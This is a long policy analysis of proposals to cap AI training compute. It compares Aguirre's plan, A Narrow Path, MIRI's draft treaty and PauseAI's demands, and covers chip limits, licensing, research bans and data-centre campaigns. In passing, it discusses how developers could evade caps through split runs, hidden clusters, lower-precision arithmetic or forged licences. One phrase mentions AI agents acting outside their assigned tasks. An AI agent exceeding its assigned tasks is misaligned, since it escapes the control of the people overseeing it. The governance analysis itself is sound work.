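The two plans also differ in how they would catch offenders. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* includes on-site inspectors and surveillance by satellite and aircraft. Aguirre's plan relies mainly on the chips and on cryptography, and has no method for finding undeclared clusters.

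### How long a cluster needs to reach the cap

At full speed, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s takes 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. The table treats Aguirre's speed limit as a limit on training clusters, which it would be if governments enforced it through the connections between chips.

| | Keep the Future Human | *A Narrow Path* |
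|---|---|---|
| Duties begin at | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Run cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Speed limit in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to the run cap at full speed | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Time to the run cap at 40% utilisation | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |

Both plans cap a training run at 10^27 FLOP, but *A Narrow Path* is much stricter because of its cluster cap. Under Aguirre's limits, a developer could reach the run cap within a year, so both limits matter. Under *A Narrow Path*, a lab that won't spend more than a year on a run could use only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, roughly an eighth of the run cap. Lowering the run cap to 2 × 10^26 FLOP would make no difference to that lab.

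The run cap in *A Narrow Path* would still have some use. A developer could train one model in stages over several years, moving it to newer chips as they came out, or split a run across several clusters. Each cluster would be legal, so only a limit on total training compute would stop the model from growing.

The slower clusters would also give inspectors more time. If a company or a government secretly started a forbidden run on a cluster of the largest legal size, inspectors would have years to notice under *A Narrow Path* and months under Aguirre's limits. This advantage disappears if the offender can link ten legal clusters, which together would reach 10^27 FLOP in the same 116 days. It shrinks if better algorithms make a model dangerous long before its training reaches the cap. It also depends on the offender not having a larger cluster hidden somewhere, and hiding a small facility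 is more plausible than hiding a large one.

Each plan keeps the same ratio of training compute to cluster speed at both of its levels. A cluster at Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days, and one at his upper limit would reach 10^27 in the same time. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he explains that the training figure corresponds to several months of computing on a cluster at the threshold. The pairing is based on how long training runs usually last, not on an estimate of how fast a model can safely run. That may be why the speed limit is so far above human speed.

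The same footnote equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 16-bit precision, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the B200 figure holds only for much less precise arithmetic. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre had proposed counting 16-bit operations and converting other operations to their 16-bit equivalent. Without such a rule, a company could have several times as many chips under one reading of the speed limit as under another.

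### Who could change the numbers

Aguirre describes both caps as starting values. In the example in *Keep the Future Human*, the United States would begin by asking companies to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and would build a register of large runs within about a year. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe. Aguirre suggests provable guarantees as the standard for safety, but gives no formula or timetable for changing the limit in either direction.

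He acknowledges that a fixed cap could quickly lose its value. He cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in two and a half years and 10^25 in five. If the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Hardware is a separate problem. The cost of a given performance has fallen by about 30% a year, so a speed limit applies to ever cheaper clusters. Aguirre says in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* that compute-based regulations "won't work forever".

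In ControlAI's scheme, the AI Safety Board would adjust the licensing thresholds as AI develops. The twenty-year goal of *A Narrow Path* makes this difficult. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 every year, a ceiling that fell to match, like Yudkowsky's, would drop from 10^27 FLOP to about 10^19 in twenty years. A single H100-equivalent can perform that many operations in less than eight hours, so no regulator could enforce the limit. Algorithms may well improve more slowly, especially if the cap holds back research, but a twenty-year plan can't rely on compute limits alone. One commenter on the announcement called this the plan's main weakness, because governments can't easily block algorithmic progress by monitoring large data centres.

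### Why 10^27?

Aguirre gives only one reason for choosing 10^27 FLOP. In a footnote in *Keep the Future Human*, he says that it is more than any AI system had used at the time, and adds that a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified. He offers no evidence that models below 10^27 FLOP are safe, and he expects some of them to be powerful and dangerous. ControlAI doesn't assume that they are safe either, since its prohibitions apply even to models below every threshold.

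Because Aguirre's proposed cap was just above the frontier, no company would have had to delete a model or withdraw a product when he proposed it. He also argues that the world would lose little by stopping there. AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and a developer could use half of the permitted compute for general training and half for a specialty such as medicine. If some benefits require superhuman AI, people could wait until it is safe, and almost everyone would still enjoy them. This is less comforting for people who are seriously ill now, and Aguirre lists cures for disease among the things that stronger AI might bring sooner.

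Aguirre's argument for stopping is precautionary. In *Close the Gates* he writes that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control, and that the dangerous step might be the next generation of models or the one after. Stopping will only get harder, and a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to use it. This is a good argument for stopping early, but it doesn't support a cap that leaves room for models larger than any that exist, because the next generation might then be legal. He also suggests that a tenfold difference in training could be like the difference between a three-year-old and a thirty-year-old. The comparison is loose, but anyone who takes it seriously should want a better reason for raising the cap from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP than that the frontier had moved.

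A harder problem is that models have become much more capable without passing the cap. An early version of *Close the Gates* said that no AI system could reliably carry out formal reasoning through many steps. Aguirre corrected this after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* list o3, a successor, as an example of strong intelligence, which Aguirre defines as matching human experts at what a model does best. By his account, a model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP already had one of the three properties that make up AGI.

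Aguirre thought the risks below the cap were probably manageable as long as models stayed comparable to the best ones of the time. The cap can't keep them comparable while training methods keep improving. He counts this improvement among the benefits of his plan, since people would get better AI from the same compute. He also allows that large enough numbers of connected models below the cap might be able to create superhuman AI. His main protection against that is the limit on running speed, which he loosened ten-thousandfold.

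The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) challenges 10^27 most directly, proposing a cap a thousand times lower. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a cap should be conservative because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, current models are already strong, and algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect. Aguirre accepts most of these premises. He can still defend the higher cap as a backstop against superintelligence, with liability and licensing to deal with everything below it, but those rules would have to be working before a model under the cap becomes dangerous.

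## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement with a cap at 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement that would halt AI development far below the frontier. It would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling Miotti and Wasil proposed two years earlier. It would also strictly limit the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored facilities and ban much of the research into better training methods. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and call their numbers best guesses.

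### What the draft forbids

The draft agreement would let developers train freely below 10^22 FLOP, require approval before runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban runs above 10^24. It would also cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP. The main cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. MIRI estimates that a run at the main cap would cost around a million dollars.

A developer who wants approval must show its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the data centre, check that the code uses only whitelisted methods, and both countries' inspectors must approve in writing. Once training has begun, the agency can ask for intermediate copies of the model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions,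 even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models under supervision. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second joins them, or if they work on a task together. Two servers with eight H100s each could therefore be in one building without being declared, but a third would put the cluster over the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

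### Who may change the numbers

The Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council would oversee the agency. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any of the agency's decisions. If waiting would be a security risk, the agency's director could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The agency would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to find out whether the thresholds need changing. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

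This procedure is clearer than the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which had no voting rule. It also makes the cap hard to raise or lower. That is useful when a government wants to loosen the cap under commercial pressure, but if better algorithms made training with 10^24 FLOP dangerous, either of the two countries could block a permanent reduction.

An earlier version gave the two powers less control. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Its *Article IV* set the same FLOP limits, but a two-thirds majority of the council could grant exceptions, and a developer who heard nothing for 30 days could go ahead. By November, MIRI had replaced this automatic approval with a requirement that the two inspectors sign.

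A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or permanently disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware. One commenter on the draft asked why a superpower would agree to such terms. An author replied that staying out would be unattractive because countries outside the agreement would struggle to get chips and would risk having their AI projects disrupted. This answer is reasonable for most countries but weaker for the United States and China, since each would have only the other to fear.

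### Why the cap is below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. The institute didn't think even the much larger frontier models of 2025 posed the kind of danger it worries about, so it needs a reason to set the cap below them.

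MIRI's main reason for the cap is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but there is no reliable way to translate loss into an ability such as carrying out AI research. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both were improving rapidly. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

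The authors also expect one to two years to pass before an agreement takes effect. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and suspect that the recent rate is much higher. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods after one year, and 9 × 10^24 after two. A developer who trained up to the cap could then match DeepSeek-V3 or do somewhat better. The cap is therefore less severe than a comparison with 2025 models suggests, provided the developer may use methods invented before the agreement takes effect. The whitelist would allow these methods, because it is meant to exclude only later ones.

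Finally, they thought the models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up the companies' own research, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If models that could do AI research became widely available, restrictions on research would be much harder to verify.

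These reasons justify a wide margin of safety, but they don't determine how wide. MIRI calls its cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It also argues against setting the cap too low, since every reduction gives up useful AI and smaller runs are harder to detect. Someone who mainly fears unemployment might want a cap that prevents any improvement on existing models. MIRI would accept better models if it knew how much improvement was safe, but it stays below the frontier because it doesn't know.

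### Existing models and the limit on post-training

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using every model that exists when the agreement takes effect, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have made possessing GPT-4 illegal. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable.

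If a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP of training to a model already trained with 10^26, the result might be better than any earlier model. The draft therefore counts any further training of an old model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. A company could still adapt an old model to a new task, but it couldn't run a very large programme of reinforcement learning on it.

The limit applies to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Read literally, the draft would let a developer post-train a model repeatedly in steps just under 10^22 FLOP without approval for any of them. The European Commission avoids this by counting cumulative compute. The draft also has no explicit rule on distillation. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could learn from the outputs of an older model trained with a hundred times as much compute, unless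 the agency kept that method off the whitelist.

Letting old models run is also a bigger concession now than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. They warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe in use, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive monitoring. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Governments starting an agreement today would have to decide what to do about models like that, which a limit on training wouldn't address.

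### How long 16 chips would take

Sixteen H100s have a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation they manage half of that, and the time to reach the threshold for monitoring is

10^22 / (0.5 × 1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 1.3 million seconds

or about two weeks. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days for the same run. The difference is that they assume training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Their rule for counting FLOP takes either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a developer who uses 8-bit arithmetic reaches every limit in half the time. The rule also closes the loophole in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations.

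| Training compute | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (cap) | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about the largest run by late 2025) | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

The chip limit is meant to prevent secret violations of the cap. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could easily pass 10^22 FLOP, but would have to run them continuously for at least two years to reach 10^24. MIRI notes that nobody has ever trained a model for that long, and that someone might notice such a run. The chip limit protects less well against illegal post-training, because the same chips would reach the post-training limit within months. The draft's 1,280-gigabyte limit on a cluster's total memory would help a little. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes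 even at 8 bits per parameter, which leaves little room for the other values that ordinary training must store.

### Whether the chip limit is too low

One commenter argued that a limit under which it would take 2,000 years to reach the frontier is far stricter than necessary. The largest training runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, the commenter reasoned, so the rules could safely allow runs somewhat smaller than those. If the ban should keep the 2025 frontier out of reach for 50 years, and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of ten, a limit of about 64 chips would be enough.

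An author replied that the commenter wanted to keep people away from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the draft is meant to keep them away from 10^24. At 50% utilisation, 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers, so anyone with a few million dollars could break the cap without declaring anything. Another reader pointed out that algorithms had improved by far more than a factor of ten over the previous 50 years.

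The second reply matters more, because how long the frontier stays out of reach depends much more on whether governments can slow down research than on the choice between 16 and 64 chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the paper's rate, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. After about seven years, 16 chips could match the largest run of 2025 within one year of training, and 64 chips could reach that point a little over a year earlier. If algorithms stopped improving, even 64 chips would need centuries to match that run.

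A lower limit is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and expect data centres with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that a limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, yet the draft allows the limit to be cut to eight if 16 proves too high. The commenter's 64 chips would also be hard to find, so the objection doesn't solve this problem.

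### Eight chips in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a lower limit, making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, twice as long as the draft's 16. The book's limit applies to what a person owns, while the draft's applies to chips that share a site or a network.

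In the book's online supplement, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a limit of eight chips as an example, without deriving it. They argue that it isn't worth working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be, because a limit that is too low only stops a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while everyone dies if it is too high. They add that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few private owners would notice the rule.

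The argument works only if a low limit costs little. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier writes that mainstream AI safety organisations see such policies as impossible to implement and likely to tank the global economy. The claim about the economy seems too strong for the chip limit alone, because companies could own as many chips as they liked if they accepted monitoring, and could still sell access to existing models. It is more plausible for the whole programme, because companies and investors have spent heavily in the expectation of better models. Scher and colleagues themselves list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks.

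Collier also argues that the chip limit depends on the theory that a single system will suddenly improve itself so far that other AI systems can't keep it in check and the amount of hardware hardly matters. If progress is more gradual, Collier argues, people will see dangerous abilities developing and can tighten the rules in time. In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said that his case doesn't depend on a sudden jump. The draft agreement depends on a sudden jump less than the book might suggest, since gradual algorithmic progress would also make a limit on chips ineffective.

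### Why the authors would also restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a cap would fail without them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the size of the cluster that inspectors have to look for falls just as fast. A model that takes 16 chips to train today would take about five next year, two the year after and less than one the year after that. Eventually, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

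A sudden advance could be worse, because it would give little warning. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They also worry that someone might find an approach quite different from deep learning that needs far less compute from the start.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

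- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly improve its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across many separate sites, or for getting around the FLOP thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Coalition Technical Body would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities. MIRI compares the scheme to US law on nuclear secrets, under which some information is secret from the moment someone produces it.

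To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The whitelist also helps, because a developer who secretly found a better training method couldn't use it in an approved run without showing it to the inspectors.

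But the categories are vague. "Significantly" and "dramatically" leave most decisions to the agency, and methods that make a model more reliable often make it more capable too. When a commenter asked how the boundary would work, one of the authors replied that the team didn't have good answers yet. The authors also acknowledge that tracking the staff of large companies wouldn't catch a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary hardware.

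Another commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence, and concludes that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing a limit that low. A single H100 can perform that many operations in just over a day. If the commenter is right, no chip limit could prevent superintelligence once the method was known, and the halt would depend entirely on nobody discovering or sharing it. The authors accept much of this and recommend starting soon, while training still takes a lot of hardware. Even an imperfectly enforced research ban could help, since slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would keep the chip limit effective for almost three times as long.

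### The dispute over an exit

The draft names some conditions for ending the halt, though critics who share MIRI's concern about superintelligence have complained that it has no plan for doing so. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The draft has no test for whether these conditions have been met and no timetable for raising the cap.

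The main rival to MIRI's draft is Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, the United States and China would track AI chips and jointly control how fast AI advances, gradually raising a ceiling on capabilities. Companies would develop superintelligence in the open over about a decade. To stop one company or government from gaining too much power, they would have to publish the research behind their models so that others with enough compute could build comparable ones. MIRI's draft would make publishing much of that research a crime, to keep small clusters from becoming dangerous.

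Supporters of Plan A think that MIRI's halt would slow the research that could end it, a problem that the low ceilings of 2023 also faced. They argue that alignment researchers need compute, money and capable models as well as time. One critic therefore wants developers to keep scaling until they reach the most powerful models that people can confidently control. The critic agrees that a halt might need to last decades, but not that it must, and reports that such agreements often collapsed in war games. How much researchers learn during a halt matters a great deal if it is likely to break down after a few years.

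Scher and colleagues reply that counting on AI to solve alignment would be irresponsible. The first human-level systems may not be good enough for the task, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. People would also have to be confident that the systems were trustworthy, or that they could get useful work out of untrustworthy ones, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. They grant that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but want an agreement that can last longer if the problem proves hard. They also accept that the agreement might fail, and that leaders could have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret project and the risk of abandoning the halt.

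One defender of the draft thinks the two plans differ less than their supporters believe, because both eventually allow superintelligence and MIRI's would let the international body approve larger runs once developers had made a convincing case that they were safe. Another suggests that safety researchers could ask the same body for more compute when an experiment needed it. The draft permits such exceptions, so the cap needn't block all research on stronger models. But researchers would need the body's approval, the United States or China could veto an exception, and the draft doesn't specify how strong the evidence of safety would have to be.

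## How campaigners have argued for a cap

Campaigners who want to limit AI disagree on what to measure. Those who fear AI could cause human extinction usually ask for a cap on training compute, while those who object to data centres ask for limits on electricity or construction. In 2026 some campaigners made both arguments together, even though the two kinds of limit have little in common.

### A pause button for training runs

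*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let authorities temporarily halt training above a chosen amount of compute. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work by MIRI researchers. One of the paper's eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The paper cites a forecast that labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027.

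Their chapter on thresholds mentions 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, figures that regulatory proposals often use, but doesn't commit to either. In those proposals, exceeding a threshold brings closer scrutiny, whereas the pause button is supposed to stop the run.

The authors prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger because tests only cover dangers that someone has thought of. Aviation regulators can estimate risks from a long record of accidents, but advanced AI has no such record and may fail in ways nobody predicted. The authors accept that compute is only an indirect sign of danger, but a regulator can know it in advance. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which they thought were too complicated for a trigger but useful in an investigation.

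An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the limit as algorithms improve. The authors want regulators to be able to act quickly, and point to the EU, where the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without full parliamentary approval. To choose the new number, the panel could use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model matches an earlier one with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest would be

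new limit = old limit × (compute of the new model / compute of the old model)

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP matches the scores of an older one that took 8 × 10^24. The limit would fall to 2.5 × 10^24.

This approach still relies on tests, but their errors matter less. If a test misses a danger, the limit ends up somewhat too high, whereas under a rule based on tests alone the training would continue. The proposal also includes a substantial safety margin until the tests improve. A bigger weakness is that the panel can only react after someone has trained a more efficient model. Labs would also have a good reason to keep better methods secret, because revealing one would lower their own limit. The panel would need the labs' private compute totals and test results, since their publications might leave out the best methods.

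### How authorities could halt a run

The most direct way to enforce a cap is a chip that counts its own operations and stops at a limit. In one design, each chip would sit in a sealed box with a small supervising processor, which would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers that training started from, would give the total FLOP used to produce the finished model. This could enforce a cap on a single run even if the developer moved the run between clusters. But nobody makes such chips yet, and the design needs several years of research. Simple counters on individual chips would be easier to evade, because a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit.

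Offline licensing could arrive sooner, perhaps within a year, through updates to the software built into existing chips. Each licence would allow a chip to perform a set number of operations, after which it would need a new licence. To halt training, the authority would stop issuing licences. The chips wouldn't need an internet connection, since someone could deliver the licence on a physical device. Intel already uses a similar system to switch on paid features in its Xeon processors. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the software version as easy to install but not very resistant to tampering, and warn that people might forge licences.

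How quickly licensing stops a run depends on how much computing each licence allows. If each licence covered a month, 100,000 H100-equivalents with new licences could perform another 10^26 FLOP after the authority had decided to stop them. Licences would have to last less than three days to keep the remaining compute below 10^25 FLOP. Because a licence covers any use of the chip, withholding it would shut down a chatbot as well as a training run.

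A third approach limits how many chips can communicate with each other, or how fast. Data centres could install slower cables fairly soon, and manufacturers could later build the limit into the chips. The authors doubt that such limits will work for long, citing DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. They recommend them only alongside controls on total compute.

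They also propose chips that encrypt a model during training, so that nobody can release it without a key from an oversight body. That would prevent a hasty release and make theft harder. But the lab could still use the model internally, so the chips wouldn't address the concern that the danger begins there.

### PauseAI's demands

In its October 2024 demands, PauseAI (2024) wanted governments to permit the training of general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if developers could guarantee their safety. The Future of Life Institute's letter of 2023 had used the same words without a number. PauseAI gave three tests, any one of which was enough to bring a model under the ban:

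- more than 10^12 parameters
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- capabilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's

The FLOP test is stricter than the slogan. Training GPT-4 probably took about twice the compute the test allows, so a developer who repeated it exactly would have broken the rule. The parameter test would mostly catch models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Training a model with a trillion total parameters and 30 billion active ones on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the FLOP limit. The third test resembles the one in the 2023 letter, but it depends on a forecast, which the developer is usually best placed to make.

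PauseAI also wanted an international agency to approve new runs above a much lower limit, such as 1 billion parameters. Parameter count is a poor basis for such a limit. Of the European Commission's two example models, the one with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than the one with 3.8 billion, but only the larger model would need approval.

By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had changed its main demand to a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The demand probably stopped mentioning GPT-4 because that model was almost two years old and several companies were selling better ones. The new wording won't go out of date in the same way, but it gives regulators no fixed reference point for setting a limit. The pause would still last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In the 2024 version, PauseAI accepted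 that this might never happen, in which case nobody should ever train them.

PauseAI also responds to the worry that better chips would cause a sudden jump in AI after a pause. It quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who argues that if the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.5 years, the same money will buy 16 times as much compute after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. PauseAI thinks there are good arguments that such a jump won't happen, but it supports pausing the relevant hardware improvements too.

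Cheaper chips would also make a cap harder to enforce during the pause. At the $1.80 per H100-hour that Heim assumed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million in chip time. At Belrose's rate of improvement, it would cost about $780,000 after ten years and $49,000 after twenty, before counting any gains from better algorithms. PauseAI expects that training a superintelligent model will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less. It therefore suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as governments ban illegal pornography. That comparison isn't very encouraging, because such bans haven't stopped people from sharing the material, and a single leak could make a secret training method widely available.

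### The campaigns against data centres

Other campaigners start from the harm to people who live near a data centre or share its electricity grid. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), endorsed by groups such as the consumer organisation Public Citizen, lists measures that American states and towns could adopt. One is a statewide moratorium on new data centres. The toolkit favours acting at state level because a new data centre affects people well beyond the town that approves it. Another measure, set out in AI Now Institute's *Protect Grid Stability*, is an annual cap on the electricity that a supplier may sell to data centres, for example 25% of in-state sales in Maine.

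These campaigners also doubt the promised benefits of data centres. Public Citizen argues that developers rarely deliver the local jobs they promise, and that more than half of data centres' electricity comes from fossil fuels. When Maine's legislators debated a moratorium, its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said nobody had shown that the trade-offs would benefit ratepayers, water use or the local economy. An opponent replied that a moratorium would make Maine look "closed for business" and keep communities from competing for investment and jobs, as Mother Jones (2026) reported.

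The technology think tank ITIF rejects the argument about household bills. Its *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026) calls moratoriums a sledgehammer for problems that governments could solve more cheaply. Its *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) recommends faster grid connections for every kind of project, including housing and hospitals. Faster connections are a serious alternative to a ban if electricity prices are the only concern. They don't address objections to AI itself, and they would let companies build large training clusters sooner.

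CASSE, an American group that campaigns against economic growth, sought to combine the causes of AI safety and environmental protection in the Limits to AI Act, which it proposed in November 2026. Kirsten Stade presented the act in *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026). She begins with AI agents that acted outside their assigned tasks and the risk of human extinction, then turns to energy, water, air pollution and noise. She describes the act as limiting the threats AI poses to people and nature.

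She measures the industry's growth by power, in gigawatts. The largest data centre of 2010, in Chicago, could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Some now draw up to 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, and Nvidia has announced one a hundred times larger than the Chicago building. These figures help to explain the strain on electricity grids, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because an uncontrollable model could come from a fairly small data centre.

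### Extinction, consent and ecological cost

Dave Rollo of CASSE argues in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026) that humans pushed other species aside because humans were more intelligent, and that the pursuit of economic growth is now driving companies to build something more intelligent than humans. The analogy gives a reason to fear superhuman AI, but it doesn't show how much compute would produce it. Someone persuaded by Rollo should want a limit on capabilities, or a cautious limit on training compute as a substitute. Either limit should apply worldwide, since a model trained elsewhere would be just as dangerous.

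Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. That worry is reasonable for licensing, which large companies can afford more easily. An absolute ceiling on compute would stop the largest companies first, but if they could keep selling the models they had already trained, as under MIRI's draft agreement, a newcomer might never be allowed to catch up.

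The argument from democratic consent is about who should decide how AI is developed. Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, notes that large technology companies have put about $1 trillion into the AI boom, which society could have spent on housing, medicines or renewable energy. PauseAI thinks that superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control. Both arguments support a right of approval more than a particular ceiling, because people could consent to a very large model or refuse a small one. PauseAI also says that the American public strongly supports a pause, but people can want a pause without having a view on whether the limit should be 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

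A town can reasonably decide whether to put up with a data centre's noise in return for tax revenue, but it can't consent to a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else. This is why PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its treaty. Even where the harms are local, the opponent in Maine had a reasonable objection, because a statewide ban would overrule towns that wanted a data centre.

Ecological arguments support a limit on the industry's total use of resources, however many models it trains. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede (2026) modelled emissions under growth scenarios from the International Energy Agency and McKinsey. In the worst case, AI data centres would use up the global carbon budget by 2040. Constructing the buildings and manufacturing the servers could produce emissions of the same order as running them. A cap on electricity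 would miss much of the emissions from construction and manufacturing, because a company could stay within it while replacing its chips every two years.

### FLOP, megawatts and buildings

The conversion between electricity and training compute is simple:

training compute = power × FLOP per joule × seconds

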